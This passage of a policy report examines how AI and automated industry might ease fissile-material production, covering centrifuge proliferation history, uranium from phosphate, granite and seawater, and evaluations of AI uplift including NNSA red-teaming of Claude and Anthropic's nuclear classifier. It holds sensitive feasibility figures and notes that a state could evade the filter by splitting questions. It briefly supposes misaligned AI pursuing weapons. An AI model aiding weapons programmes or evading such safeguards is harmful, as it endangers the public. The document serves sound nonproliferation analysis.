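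His chapter for Sokolski's volume counts twenty countries that had acquired centrifuges. Seventeen of them started with small, simple machines of a kind that export controls do not effectively restrict, and fourteen developed these without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. He therefore thinks nearly any state, even a developing one, could probably build a basic machine.

In 1960 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that centrifuges would make nuclear arms harder to control, and the United States persuaded research programmes across the West to classify their work. Nine countries still had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade. Israel, France, China and Australia had started by 1965, and Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil followed in the 1970s.

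Kemp found that technology was a real barrier at first, but that the barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov quotes him explaining that weapons technology had "remained static" while states' own capabilities had "steadily grown". By this account, enrichment became easier in the 1980s without a breakthrough, because general engineering improved while the basic machine stayed the same. Automated manufacturing could continue this trend, although for most states there may be little of the technological barrier left to remove.

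Kemp's chapter reports that small groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years, and his 2025 lecture puts the average development time at about 24 months. Australia's program was the slowest, at about six years. It never employed more than six people, and none of them had experience in the relevant fields. These times cover research and development up to a technology good enough for a weapons plant, and building the plant took longer.

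Kemp thought that controls still limited the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb, but he doubted that they could remain the main defence.

### Replies to the study

Some specialists had reached similar conclusions. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, wrote that even moderately advanced nations could build and operate centrifuges. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely accepted Kemp's argument in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He counts 13 countries that built enrichment facilities unaided and Kemp's chapter counts 14, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. His main addition is the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only nine states were known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining it, and all but Iraq and Syria chose or were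 persuaded to stop well short of a weapon.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether the countries that most wanted the bomb needed foreign help. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable foreign purchases. Kemp's chapter says that several countries thought to have depended on foreign help, including Pakistan and Iran, had programmes before it arrived, and that these had either succeeded by then or would almost certainly have succeeded without it. That claim is partly a judgement about what would have happened, which counting programmes cannot settle.

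Many of the countries in Kemp's account were industrial economies, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Sweden, so their success is better evidence about other industrial economies than about poor or badly governed countries. The figure of 14 out of 20 also leaves out failed programmes, because all 20 countries succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. It measures how often successful countries managed without help, not the chance that a new programme would succeed.

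Montgomery gives the most sceptical reading in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that the net effect of the spread of centrifuges has been "a nonproliferation success". His main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were incomplete, and buyers did not get the practical knowledge behind them. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for simpler programmes developed at home. Intelligence agencies that penetrated the network could also follow the parts to its customers.

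Kemp agrees with much of this, writing that Khan's help was often unreliable and may have slowed Pakistan down. The case shows that buying a bad design is a poor way to get a centrifuge, but it is much weaker evidence about countries that develop their own. It therefore supports Montgomery's doubts about technology transfer more than his general conclusion that new technologies have little net effect. An automated industry that designed and made its own equipment would not need a network like Khan's.

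Lack of practical knowledge probably delays programmes more often than it stops them. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* judges that a programme without this knowledge is likely to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

### Many capable states, nine armed ones

The number of nuclear-armed states did not rise sharply after the 1970s, which suggests that cost had not been the main thing holding states back. Seven of today's nine had built a weapon or tested a nuclear device by 1974, and only Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. South Africa also built weapons and then gave them up. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden all developed centrifuges and have no nuclear weapons.

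New weapons programmes seem to have become rarer. Kemp's lecture counts about 25 since 1940, or roughly one every three years, but since 1990 the rate has been only about one every six years. The later rate rests on very few cases, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' security at the same time. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap enrichment automatically leads to more weapons programmes.

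Cheap enrichment changed how states pursued the bomb. According to Kemp's chapter, every aspiring nuclear-weapons state since 1975 has considered the centrifuge. Pakistan used it to make the material for its first weapon. North Korea started with plutonium and added centrifuges later. Iraq, Libya and Iran all made centrifuge enrichment central to their efforts. Lower costs appear to have affected which route states chose more than whether they sought a weapon.

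Some capable countries stopped because they had little reason to continue. Montgomery thinks weak motivation kept Japan, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea. Others faced outside pressure or could not make their programmes work. Libya had both problems. Its programme was struggling when American and British agencies uncovered its suppliers and it agreed to disarm. Knowing that nine states are armed is not enough to distinguish these causes, which have different implications. A country without a motive would still lack one if enrichment cost a tenth as much. A country held back by poor engineering might succeed with better AI, and one held back by fear of discovery might go ahead if it thought it could hide its programme.

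For most governments, the political consequences of using an enrichment plant already far outweigh its price. In the same lecture, Kemp roughly estimates the cost of sanctions on Iran since 1995 at $360 billion, 18,000 times his $20 million estimate for a small enrichment plant. Cutting the plant's price to $2 million would hardly affect that comparison.

Countries could abandon this restraint much faster than they built the capacity. Kemp said in his lecture that Japan had enough enrichment capacity for about 15 weapons a year, though he was unsure how much still worked, and that a typical full-size Dutch plant could produce enough material for 800. Countries with such plants don't need cheaper production to become nuclear powers. Their decision depends on alliances, threats and treaty commitments, which can change while the plants keep running.

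### Actors that never had the choice

The record provides much less evidence about companies, armed groups and misaligned AI systems, because restraint is visible only in actors that could have built a weapon. Sweden could have built one and decided not to, so its decision is evidence about how states behave when they have the means. An armed group that has never been able to enrich uranium has made no comparable decision, and its failure to build a bomb does not show whether it wanted one.

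Companies enrich uranium, but their record is hard to separate from that of the governments that supervise them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that Urenco's industrial founders set up the company in 1971, a year after Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed a treaty to develop centrifuges together. Urenco's peaceful record shows that a company can run very large plants under close state control, but it is little guide to what a company would do if it could build a plant without a government's knowledge.

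Many of the reasons for states' restraint would also be weaker for such actors. An armed group has no alliance to lose, and it may have little trade for sanctions to cut off. A misaligned AI system might have no alliances or trade at all, and it might not value a treaty. If AI gave these actors the capacity that Sweden had in the 1970s, Sweden's decision to stop would be weak evidence that they would stop too.

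The price of a plant does little to explain why companies and armed groups have been unable to produce nuclear weapons material. Many companies, and some armed groups, could have raised $20 million in 2014. They would still have needed several tonnes of uranium, skilled engineers and somewhere to work undisturbed, and cheaper centrifuges alone would provide none of these.

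## Would the supply of uranium still be a limit?

However cheap centrifuges become, a producer would still need about 6 tonnes of uranium to make one significant quantity of HEU. The IAEA's *Recovery of Uranium from Phosphate Ores* puts world production in 2021 at about 47,700 tonnes, so mines produced that much roughly every hour. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* reports enough uranium to support significant growth in nuclear power through 2050 and beyond.

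A government suspected of seeking nuclear weapons may still find it hard to buy uranium, and comprehensive safeguards agreements require states to report most imports and exports of it. A country that mines its own uranium doesn't need to import it. *Phosphate Fertilizers as a Proliferation-Relevant Source of Uranium* (Kelley and Fedchenko, 2017) notes that uranium is about as abundant in the Earth's crust as tin. Nearly every country therefore has some, though usually in rock that contains too little to be worth mining. If robots made labour almost free, more of that rock might be worth mining.

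### How much rock or water 6 tonnes takes

The richest class of ore in the IAEA's scheme contains more than 20 per cent uranium, so less than 30 tonnes of it would be enough for one significant quantity. Poorer sources require far more material.

| Source | Uranium content | Material containing 6 tonnes of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade ore | 0.1% | 6,000 tonnes |
| Phosphate rock | 100 parts per million | 60,000 tonnes |
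| Ordinary granite | 4 parts per million | 1.5 million tonnes |
| Seawater | 3.3 parts per billion | 1.8 billion tonnes |

These totals assume that the producer recovers all the uranium, but real plants lose some. On the IAEA's figures, the best phosphate plants recovered about 85 per cent of the uranium in the rock. At that rate, the phosphate total rises to about 70,000 tonnes.

Doing more enrichment work could reduce the feed needed to about 4 tonnes of uranium, which would cut every total in the table by about a third. Cheap centrifuges would therefore make poor sources of uranium somewhat more attractive.

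Miners can extract uranium without digging up the ore by pumping a solution through it underground and bringing up only the dissolved uranium. Kelley and Fedchenko report that this method, called in-situ recovery, supplied 48 per cent of world production in 2015. China's largest uranium mine uses it, with automated equipment and central remote control. According to World Nuclear News' *China's largest uranium mining project enters production*, construction of the mine began in July 2024, and it filled its first barrel exactly one year later.

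The IAEA says a new uranium mine usually takes 10 to 15 years to start. The Chinese figure covers only construction, by a state company that already had a deposit, so it is weak evidence that automation saves a decade. In-situ recovery also needs ore that liquid can flow through, so it doesn't work in solid granite.

### Uranium that comes with fertiliser

Phosphate rock is a poor source of uranium, but fertiliser companies already pay to dig it up and dissolve it. According to the IAEA, a large fertiliser plant processes 500,000 to 2 million tonnes a year. If the rock contains 100 parts per million of uranium, even a plant at the low end of that range would process enough for one significant quantity in about seven weeks.

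Other mines also produce uranium alongside products such as gold or fertiliser, and sales of those products cover the cost of moving the rock. An IAEA survey attributes more than 11 per cent of all uranium ever produced to mines that also sold another metal, and gold deposits alone supplied about 159,000 tonnes.

Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate for its secret weapons programme. A Belgian company built a uranium recovery unit at the Al Qaim fertiliser plant, and Kelley and Fedchenko put its output at 109 tonnes over six years, enough feed for about 18 significant quantities. Iraq had still not made a weapon when the 1991 war ended the work, so uranium supply was not the obstacle. Israel has mined phosphate in the Negev desert for the same purpose. Kelley and Fedchenko estimate that domestic uranium meets half to three-quarters of the yearly needs of its plutonium-producing Dimona reactor.

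Neither country needed AI or unusually cheap labour. A state with a large fertiliser industry could already get around controls on the uranium trade decades ago, so automation does little to make uranium easier for such a state to obtain.

Commercial recovery has been less successful. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium from Phosphates* records that American plants averaged just over 1,000 tonnes a year from 1981 to 1992 and had all stopped by 1998, after the uranium price fell. A newer process, PhosEnergy, recovered more than 92 per cent of the uranium from phosphoric acid in trials at a working American plant, but its backers cut spending on it in 2019 because uranium was cheap. A commercial-scale plant is under construction at Paradeep, India.

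Much more uranium could be recovered from phosphoric acid than is recovered now. Madehors, Chollet and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Extract uranium from phosphoric acid* that the world's phosphoric acid contained 7,500 tonnes of recoverable uranium in 2024 and could contain up to 12,000 tonnes from 2030. The 2024 figure is enough for more than 1,200 significant quantities. The IAEA thinks it very unlikely that the world's 400 or so fertiliser plants will adopt uranium recovery on a large scale, but estimates that a plant could have a recovery unit working within two to three years.

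For a state with suitable plants, the risk of detection is therefore a more serious limit than money or throughput. Iraq's agreement did not oblige it to report the uranium work at Al Qaim, so inspectors did not know about it, but foreign intelligence agencies evidently did, since the recovery unit was among the first targets bombed in 1991. The Additional Protocol has since narrowed this reporting gap in the states that accept it. The IAEA also moved the starting point of full safeguards closer to the mine in 2003 and again in 2013, although the Stimson Center (2015), a Washington think tank, expected some member states to contest the later change.

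Mined uranium must also go through a conversion plant before it can be enriched. A separate Stimson Center study finds that known cases of diversion or undeclared activity by states cluster at these plants. Controls on uranium supply can therefore work without inspecting every mine.

Syria shows how unevenly they work. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a research reactor near Damascus in 2008 and 2009, and after a two-year investigation concluded that about 10 grams of uranium had come from a pilot phosphate plant at Homs. Inspectors caught that misuse, but *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, describes other nuclear material from the Assad government's secret programme that Syria did not declare until July 2026.

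### Ordinary granite

Nobody mines ordinary granite for its uranium, but the quantity of rock is not absurdly large. A 1.5-million-tonne block of granite would measure about 83 metres on each side, and a large fertiliser plant takes in a similar weight of phosphate every year.

Money is a more immediate obstacle. Each $10 spent on digging, grinding and treating a tonne of granite adds $15 million to the cost of the 6 tonnes of uranium. Grinding hard rock takes roughly 15 kWh a tonne, so the grinding alone would use about 23 million kWh, more than 80 times the electricity that modern centrifuges need to enrich the uranium.

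*The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) describes a common hypothesis among resource analysts that the total amount of uranium rises steeply as the ore grade falls, so supplies are ample for anyone willing to pay more. Critics reply that very poor ore may take too much energy to mine and process. Supporters usually point to the Rössing mine in Namibia, which has run on very low-grade ore. The critics' objection matters for electricity generation, because a reactor fuelled with such uranium has to produce more energy than the mine consumes. It doesn't apply to a weapons programme, which can run at an energy loss.

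Automation might therefore make extracting uranium from granite affordable for a determined producer, but the work would still be hard to hide. Producing one significant quantity a year would require grinding about 4,000 tonnes of rock a day, and almost all of it would remain on the surface as waste.

### Seawater

The oceans contain about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, and no exporter controls access to it, but it is very dilute. To supply 6 tonnes in a year, a plant would have to extract all the uranium from about 58 cubic metres of seawater a second, somewhat less than the average flow of the Thames where it reaches London. Raising the year's 1.8 billion tonnes of water by just one metre would take about 5 million kWh, or 18 times the electricity for the enrichment.

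Researchers mostly try to avoid pumping by placing an absorbent material in the sea and letting currents bring the water to it. Crews then have to repeatedly collect the absorbent, remove the uranium and put the absorbent back.

The recent results are real but small:

- China National Nuclear Corporation announced in February 2026 that it had extracted uranium at kilogram scale in real marine conditions, as GMT8 Press' *China has realized kilogram-level uranium extraction from seawater* (2026) relates. A Chinese ministry repeated the claim in June, according to CGTN (2026). The company's test platform in the South China Sea covers about 670 square metres, Nuclear Engineering International reports.
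- Scientists at two Chinese universities described a new absorbent that greatly improves recovery, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *New, efficient way to extract uranium from seawater reported* (2025).
- SuperCritical Materials, a start-up in Texas, licensed an absorbent manufacturing process from the US Department of Energy in July 2026. Nuclear News' *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (2026) shows the company's design for a ship with absorbent fibres in chambers below deck.

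One kilogram of uranium is about a six-thousandth of the feed for one significant quantity. TechRadar's *China has extracted 1000g of uranium from just seawater* notes that the Chinese announcement came with no public figures for efficiency, energy use or cost per kilogram, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method would scale. China plans to improve the technology and equipment between 2026 and 2030. A better absorbent would capture more of the uranium that passes it, but even perfect capture would require 1.8 billion tonnes of seawater for one significant quantity.

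Desalination plants give a better sense of scale because they already take in seawater in bulk. The IAEA estimates that Saudi Arabia, the world's largest producer of desalinated water, could have recovered 5.8 tonnes of uranium from its desalination in 2021 if it had captured 90 per cent of the uranium in the water. That is just under the amount of feed needed for one significant quantity. Saudi phosphate could have yielded 447 to 596 tonnes of uranium in the same year.

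Throughput and time limit uranium extraction from seawater more than money does. The 2017 review *Uranium from seawater* reached a similar view about civil use, describing the scale of deployment the nuclear industry would need as questionable.

### Why a high price matters less to a weapons programme

Uranium that is too expensive for a power company may be cheap for a government that wants a bomb. The table compares the cost of 6 tonnes of uranium with the cost of the uranium used to generate nuclear electricity. The electricity figures are based on the Krško plant in Slovenia, which used 127 tonnes of natural uranium to generate 5.4 billion kWh in 2021, according to the IAEA. The market price is the 2015 European average that Kelley and Fedchenko quote. *Possible Material Outcomes of Solar Power Revolution* (2021) collects the seawater estimates. The granite figure is illustrative and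 assumes that each tonne of rock costs $20 to mine and treat.

| Source | Cost per kg of uranium | Cost of 6 tonnes | Uranium cost per kWh generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, 2015 | about $100 | $0.6 million | 0.2 cents |
| Phosphate (PhosEnergy, running costs only) | $55 | $0.3 million | 0.1 cents |
| Seawater | $600 to $1,400 | $3.6 to $8.4 million | 1.4 to 3.3 cents |
| Granite (assumed) | $5,000 | $30 million | 12 cents |

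At the top of the price range for seawater uranium, the uranium for one weapon would cost less than half of Kemp's low estimate of $20 million for a small enrichment plant. The same price would add about 3 cents per kWh to the cost of nuclear electricity, nearly a third of the 10 cents per kWh that Holdren assumes American industry pays. A large reactor needs about 250 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so its owner would pay up to $350 million a year for uranium that cost $25 million at 2015 market prices.

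The seawater figures are uncertain because no industry extracts uranium from seawater. The phosphate figure is firmer, but it excludes the cost of building the plant. PhosEnergy's developers estimated that a plant able to recover about 340 tonnes of uranium a year would cost $156 million. Spreading that over ten years of output roughly doubles the cost per kilogram and brings it close to the 2015 market price, which helps explain why nobody built such a plant.

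Power companies rejected phosphate and seawater as sources of uranium because ordinary mines were cheaper, so their choice is poor evidence that a weapons programme could not afford these sources. A state that could not buy from ordinary mines would compare the cost of phosphate or seawater with having no uranium at all.

### What cheap labour would change

Much of the work in extracting uranium is labour or skilled supervision: drilling, driving trucks, repairing pumps, handling absorbents and keeping a fault-prone chemical plant running. The old American phosphate plants show how much operating costs can depend on how well a plant is run. In 1979 dollars, the best of them ran 92 to 98 per cent of the time and cost $11 to $12 per pound of uranium oxide to operate. The worst ran 60 per cent of the time and cost $45, but it also used a different process, so better management would not have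 closed the whole gap. Kelley and Fedchenko describe an Egyptian pilot plant as dirty, dilapidated and beset by operational problems. Software that diagnosed faults well could help a plant like that, even before robots did any of the physical work.

Machinery is the next largest opportunity. If automated factories built trucks, crushers and absorbents cheaply, the capital cost that stopped PhosEnergy would fall too.

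Neither change raises the concentration of uranium in rock or seawater. Extracting the uranium would still require breaking 1.5 million tonnes of granite or bringing 1.8 billion tonnes of water into contact with an absorbent, and both take energy and space. An industrial explosion might make the energy cheap as well. Even extraction from granite could then become affordable, and the remaining limits would be land, time and the chance of detection.

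These flows grow in proportion to the number of weapons. A hundred significant quantities a year would require the uranium from about 7 million tonnes of phosphate rock, or 3 per cent of the phosphate rock mined worldwide in 2024. Using granite would require 150 million tonnes a year. A seawater plant would have to process about 5,800 cubic metres a second, roughly a third of the Mississippi's flow.

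## How much can today's AI systems help a nuclear programme?

Researchers have tried to judge how much an AI adviser would help a nuclear programme. They call this help uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves someone's chance or speed of success compared with the tools they already had. If a textbook explains something as well as the model does, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. The direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups the same task, one with the AI system and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. The main public evidence on nuclear programmes comes from weaker methods.

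### What researchers have done

He and Degtyarev (2023), in *AI and atoms*, surveyed industrial AI that could help make nuclear material. Two later papers come from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, asked experts how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes over the next five to ten years. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, looked at attacks on civil nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, published its own findings from the same discussions in its *Research Update* (2026). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a filter the company built with the US government to recognise worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

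| Assessment | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| He and Degtyarev | Survey of existing industrial AI | Likely gains in efficiency, if plant data are available |
| Bajema and Zarka | Interviews, a workshop, and a survey with 20 to 42 nuclear respondents per question | More help for capable programmes than for novices |
| Lackner and Kara | Two online meetings and expert consultations | Most help with gathering information and planning |
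| Frontier Model Forum | Expert workshops | Access to material limits attackers more than knowledge does |
| Anthropic | Filter test on artificial conversations | 96.2 per cent of labels correct |

None of the five sources compared people with an AI system to people without one. The first four are informed opinion, and the last measures how well a filter recognises a conversation, not how much the conversation would help anyone.

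### Experts expect more help for those who need it least

Bajema and Zarka's year-long study, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, comes closest to the question of production. Its survey had about 150 questions across the three kinds of weapon, and respondents answered only those within their expertise. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

The respondents broadly agreed that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They thought it might help operators improve enrichment and reprocessing and find faults, but that scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit the gains. They expected robotics and 3D printing to help incrementally with manufacturing. Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that anyone who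 needed AI to answer basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.

These are judgements from a few dozen people, and the published overview describes them with words such as "most" instead of percentages. The experts answered in 2025, before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so their views on what AI cannot do may be more out of date than their views on what a nuclear programme requires.

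The second view is also open to question. Bajema and Zarka describe making fissile material as a task that requires vast resources and infrastructure, but in Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes, small groups of engineers built working prototypes in a year or two. If he is right, many states are already close enough to the capability that a modest speed-up from AI could make a difference.

Bajema and Zarka distinguish uplift for novices from "raising the ceiling", which means making skilled people more capable. Most public discussion concerns novices, partly because people fear that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. For fissile material, the skilled group matters more, because the most likely users are governments that already employ engineers. A test of how much a model improves a beginner's answers could show little improvement even if the model would help a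 state laboratory.

### Industrial AI and the need for data

In September 2023, when most published examples of industrial AI were specialised programs rather than chatbots, He and Degtyarev sorted these programs into three groups. Fault-detection software learns how a machine normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings depart from this, ideally before the machine breaks. Optimisation software predicts how changes in a process will affect the product and looks for the best combination of settings. Automated discovery searches for solutions that people have not yet found, as AI has done in predicting the shapes of proteins.

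Civil industries already used the first two, and He and Degtyarev thought producers of nuclear material could readily adopt them if they had the data to train and check the software. They saw the most potential in automated discovery but found it was still at an early stage in nuclear science. Their survey gathered examples from many industries but did not measure how much AI would improve an enrichment plant's output.

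The need for data favours established producers, who have years of records from their own machines, over newcomers, who have none until their machines run. Specialised AI of this kind is therefore stronger evidence that production will become cheaper for existing producers than that new ones will gain access.

Since 2023, general-purpose language models have partly changed this. A user can ask one about a fault without first training it on plant records, because it has already learned a great deal of general engineering from published text. Bajema and Zarka warn that such models also produce plausible but false answers, which take expertise to recognise. Developers are also turning the models into agents, which use other software to carry out a series of tasks. An agent might keep a project's schedule or chase its suppliers, which is closer to the organisational problem that Kemp thought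 had defeated Libya.

Researchers have therefore added expert opinion about a new kind of tool, but they still have not made the measurement that was missing in 2023. This literature does not show whether a team with a language model would bring an unfamiliar plant into operation in half the usual time or in nearly the usual time.

### Why studies of theft say little about production

The Frontier Model Forum looked only at theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civil facilities. It concluded that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is access to high-quality material, not dangerous nuclear knowledge. It excluded weapons development because assessing AI's role there would have required deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. Its conclusion therefore doesn't show that AI, which mainly supplies knowledge, would be of little help in developing weapons.

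Guards and locks can stop a thief from taking fissile material, but they don't stop a government from using its own enrichment plant. The finding that access to material is the main obstacle describes a world in which material is hard to obtain. It gives no evidence on whether material would stay hard to obtain if production became easier.

Lackner and Kara's paper draws on the same project, which the Forum funded, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other. Participants in the project generally expected frontier models (the most advanced at any given time) to help an attacker most by pulling together large amounts of public information. According to Lackner and Kara, some experts objected that software could already sift data quickly before the latest models arrived, so it was unclear how much of this help was new. A trial with a comparison group could have addressed that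 objection, but more discussion among experts probably cannot.

The experts see AI as more useful for planning the theft or production of nuclear material than for the physical work. Lackner and Kara note that an attack on the highest-risk sites would probably still require someone to enter them. The Frontier Model Forum thinks nuclear security benefits from physical barriers that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack.

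### What developers count as a nuclear threshold

Several AI companies have published frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Some thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, so they formally covered nuclear weapons. Anthropic's higher threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, which is close to the case that matters most for fissile material. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but listed nuclear and radiological risk only as an area for research. Meta's 2025 framework covered chemical and biological weapons but had no nuclear threshold. None of these thresholds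 was specific to producing fissile material, and companies revise their frameworks often.

A CBRN threshold may also rest on tests of only one of the four kinds of weapon. In Anthropic's *System card* (2025), a technical report released with Claude Opus 4, the CBRN section focused on biological threats. Its tests included virology tasks and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out a worrying level of uplift, and it released the model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. It applied the same level to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. These decisions do not show that the models had become useful for making nuclear material, because the published biology results are not evidence either way.

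System cards also report how often a model responds harmlessly to dangerous requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did so at a high rate when a harmful request came in a single message. This rate measures how readily the model complies, not how much it could help. A model that reliably refuses might still be very capable if somebody removed its safeguards, and a model's answers might be useless even if it never refuses.

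Outsiders cannot easily check many of the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its analysts could not independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark scores, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing methods. Tests of AI systems on nuclear topics are even harder to check, because secrecy may prevent a government from publishing even the questions.

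### Anthropic's nuclear filter

A private company cannot judge alone whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because much of the relevant information is classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, trying to make it reveal dangerous information. They worked in a top secret environment and later also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

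Anthropic's account of the partnership concentrates on the filter that followed and does not reveal how useful NNSA found the models. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) also reported on the filter. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from harmless talk about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company generated artificial conversations for the test to avoid handing over private ones, and NNSA checked that the labels were right.

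The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. If every error was a missed concerning prompt, 3.8 per cent of all prompts equals 5.2 per cent of the concerning ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which would mean only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent could still flag none of 80 harmless prompts.

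That uncertainty matters because dangerous conversations are rare in practice. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had nothing to do with building weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

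Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the exercise is partly for show. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter has nothing to protect. This argument is strong for secret weapon designs but weaker for fissile material, because a producer of basic centrifuges may need ordinary engineering and management more than secrets, and public text contains plenty about both.

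A filter that looks for talk of nuclear weapons would probably miss a weapons programme's questions about a failing pump, a late supplier or a quarrel between two departments, because a fertiliser company could ask the same questions. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that in nuclear security it is hard to identify specialist knowledge that is harmful by itself. The filter may be good at catching careless or openly hostile users and still have little effect on a state that divides its work into ordinary questions.

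The partnership has also become less secure. By early March 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the dispute could affect the company's work with the NNSA. This matters because an assessment that relies on classified knowledge depends on good relations with the government that holds it. In September, Anthropic lost its legal fight against the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

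### Answering questions and running a plant

Developers often test a model's scientific knowledge using questions with known answers. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they can reveal that a model lacks basic knowledge, but they can't establish that a person using the model could run an enrichment plant.

One reason is that whoever wrote a test question has already decided what the problem is, left out irrelevant facts and made sure that an answer exists. In a plant, output may fall without anyone knowing why. The cause might be a bad part, a faulty sensor or a mistake on the night shift. Staff have to notice the problem, decide what to measure and choose whether to stop the machines while they investigate, and they may have to act before they are sure of the cause.

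Mistakes also add up differently in a project than on a test. A model that answers 95 out of 100 separate questions correctly gets an excellent mark. If a project has 100 steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed the first time is only 0.6 per cent. If the team notices every failure and can try each step once more with the same odds, the chance rises to 78 per cent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can detect an error, withstand it and try again, which a written test does not measure.

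A high score can therefore make a project look easier than it is. A low score can also understate how useful a model would be, because engineers can use manuals, run trials and ask colleagues instead of working from memory. A model that often fails alone might still save an experienced team months. Bajema and Zarka distinguish designing something from manufacturing it safely and reliably at scale, and theoretical knowledge from practical execution, especially under secrecy and time pressure. How much of this practical skill AI could learn is part of a larger dispute about tacit knowledge.

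Researchers could run better tests without nuclear material by asking two comparable teams to bring an unfamiliar but harmless industrial process into operation, with AI available to only one of them. They could compare the cost, the time to steady production and the share of days on which the plant ran. That share varied widely among the old American phosphate plants. Such a trial would cost far more than a set of questions and would not reproduce the secrecy of a weapons programme, but it would measure the uplift that matters, which is how much AI helps a team get a plant running and keep it running. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed shared evaluations that avoid classified information, though its proposal concerns nuclear security.

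### Two readings of the evidence

The experts agree that AI helps mainly with information, that novices gain little from it, and that physical obstacles remain. It is reasonable to find this reassuring about armed groups, because even perfect advice from AI would not remove the physical obstacles they face.

The same evidence is less comforting when it comes to governments, because if AI mostly helps those who already have expertise, it helps the actors most likely to start a weapons programme. Bajema and Zarka expect the effect to be potentially greater for countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than for established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs. Even a modest gain in speed could matter if it gave other governments less time to discover a programme and respond. Specialists expected the uplift for governments to be limited, but nobody has published a test of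 that expectation.

Neither reading settles what would happen under automated industry. An adviser helps little when the remaining obstacles are physical, but robots and automated factories would remove those obstacles. Suppose a state needs two years to develop a centrifuge, about the average in Kemp's history, and another three (an assumed figure) to build a plant. An adviser that halves the development time reduces the total from five years to four, a saving of 20 per cent. If automated factories then cut construction to six months, the total falls to a year and a half. A careful trial of the adviser alone would detect only the first saving, because people would still build everything in the trial.

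Bajema and Zarka's study mainly concludes that AI has brought gradual rather than revolutionary change, but they deliberately focused on near-term developments and avoided speculative scenarios. In their list of trends, they write that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could help overcome gaps in tacit knowledge, shorten timelines, and make production sites smaller and harder to detect. Those effects would change the requirements for skill, equipment and secrecy that make fissile material hard to produce, and assessments of chatbots cannot measure them.

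## Can AI replace the skill and organisation that nuclear programmes need?

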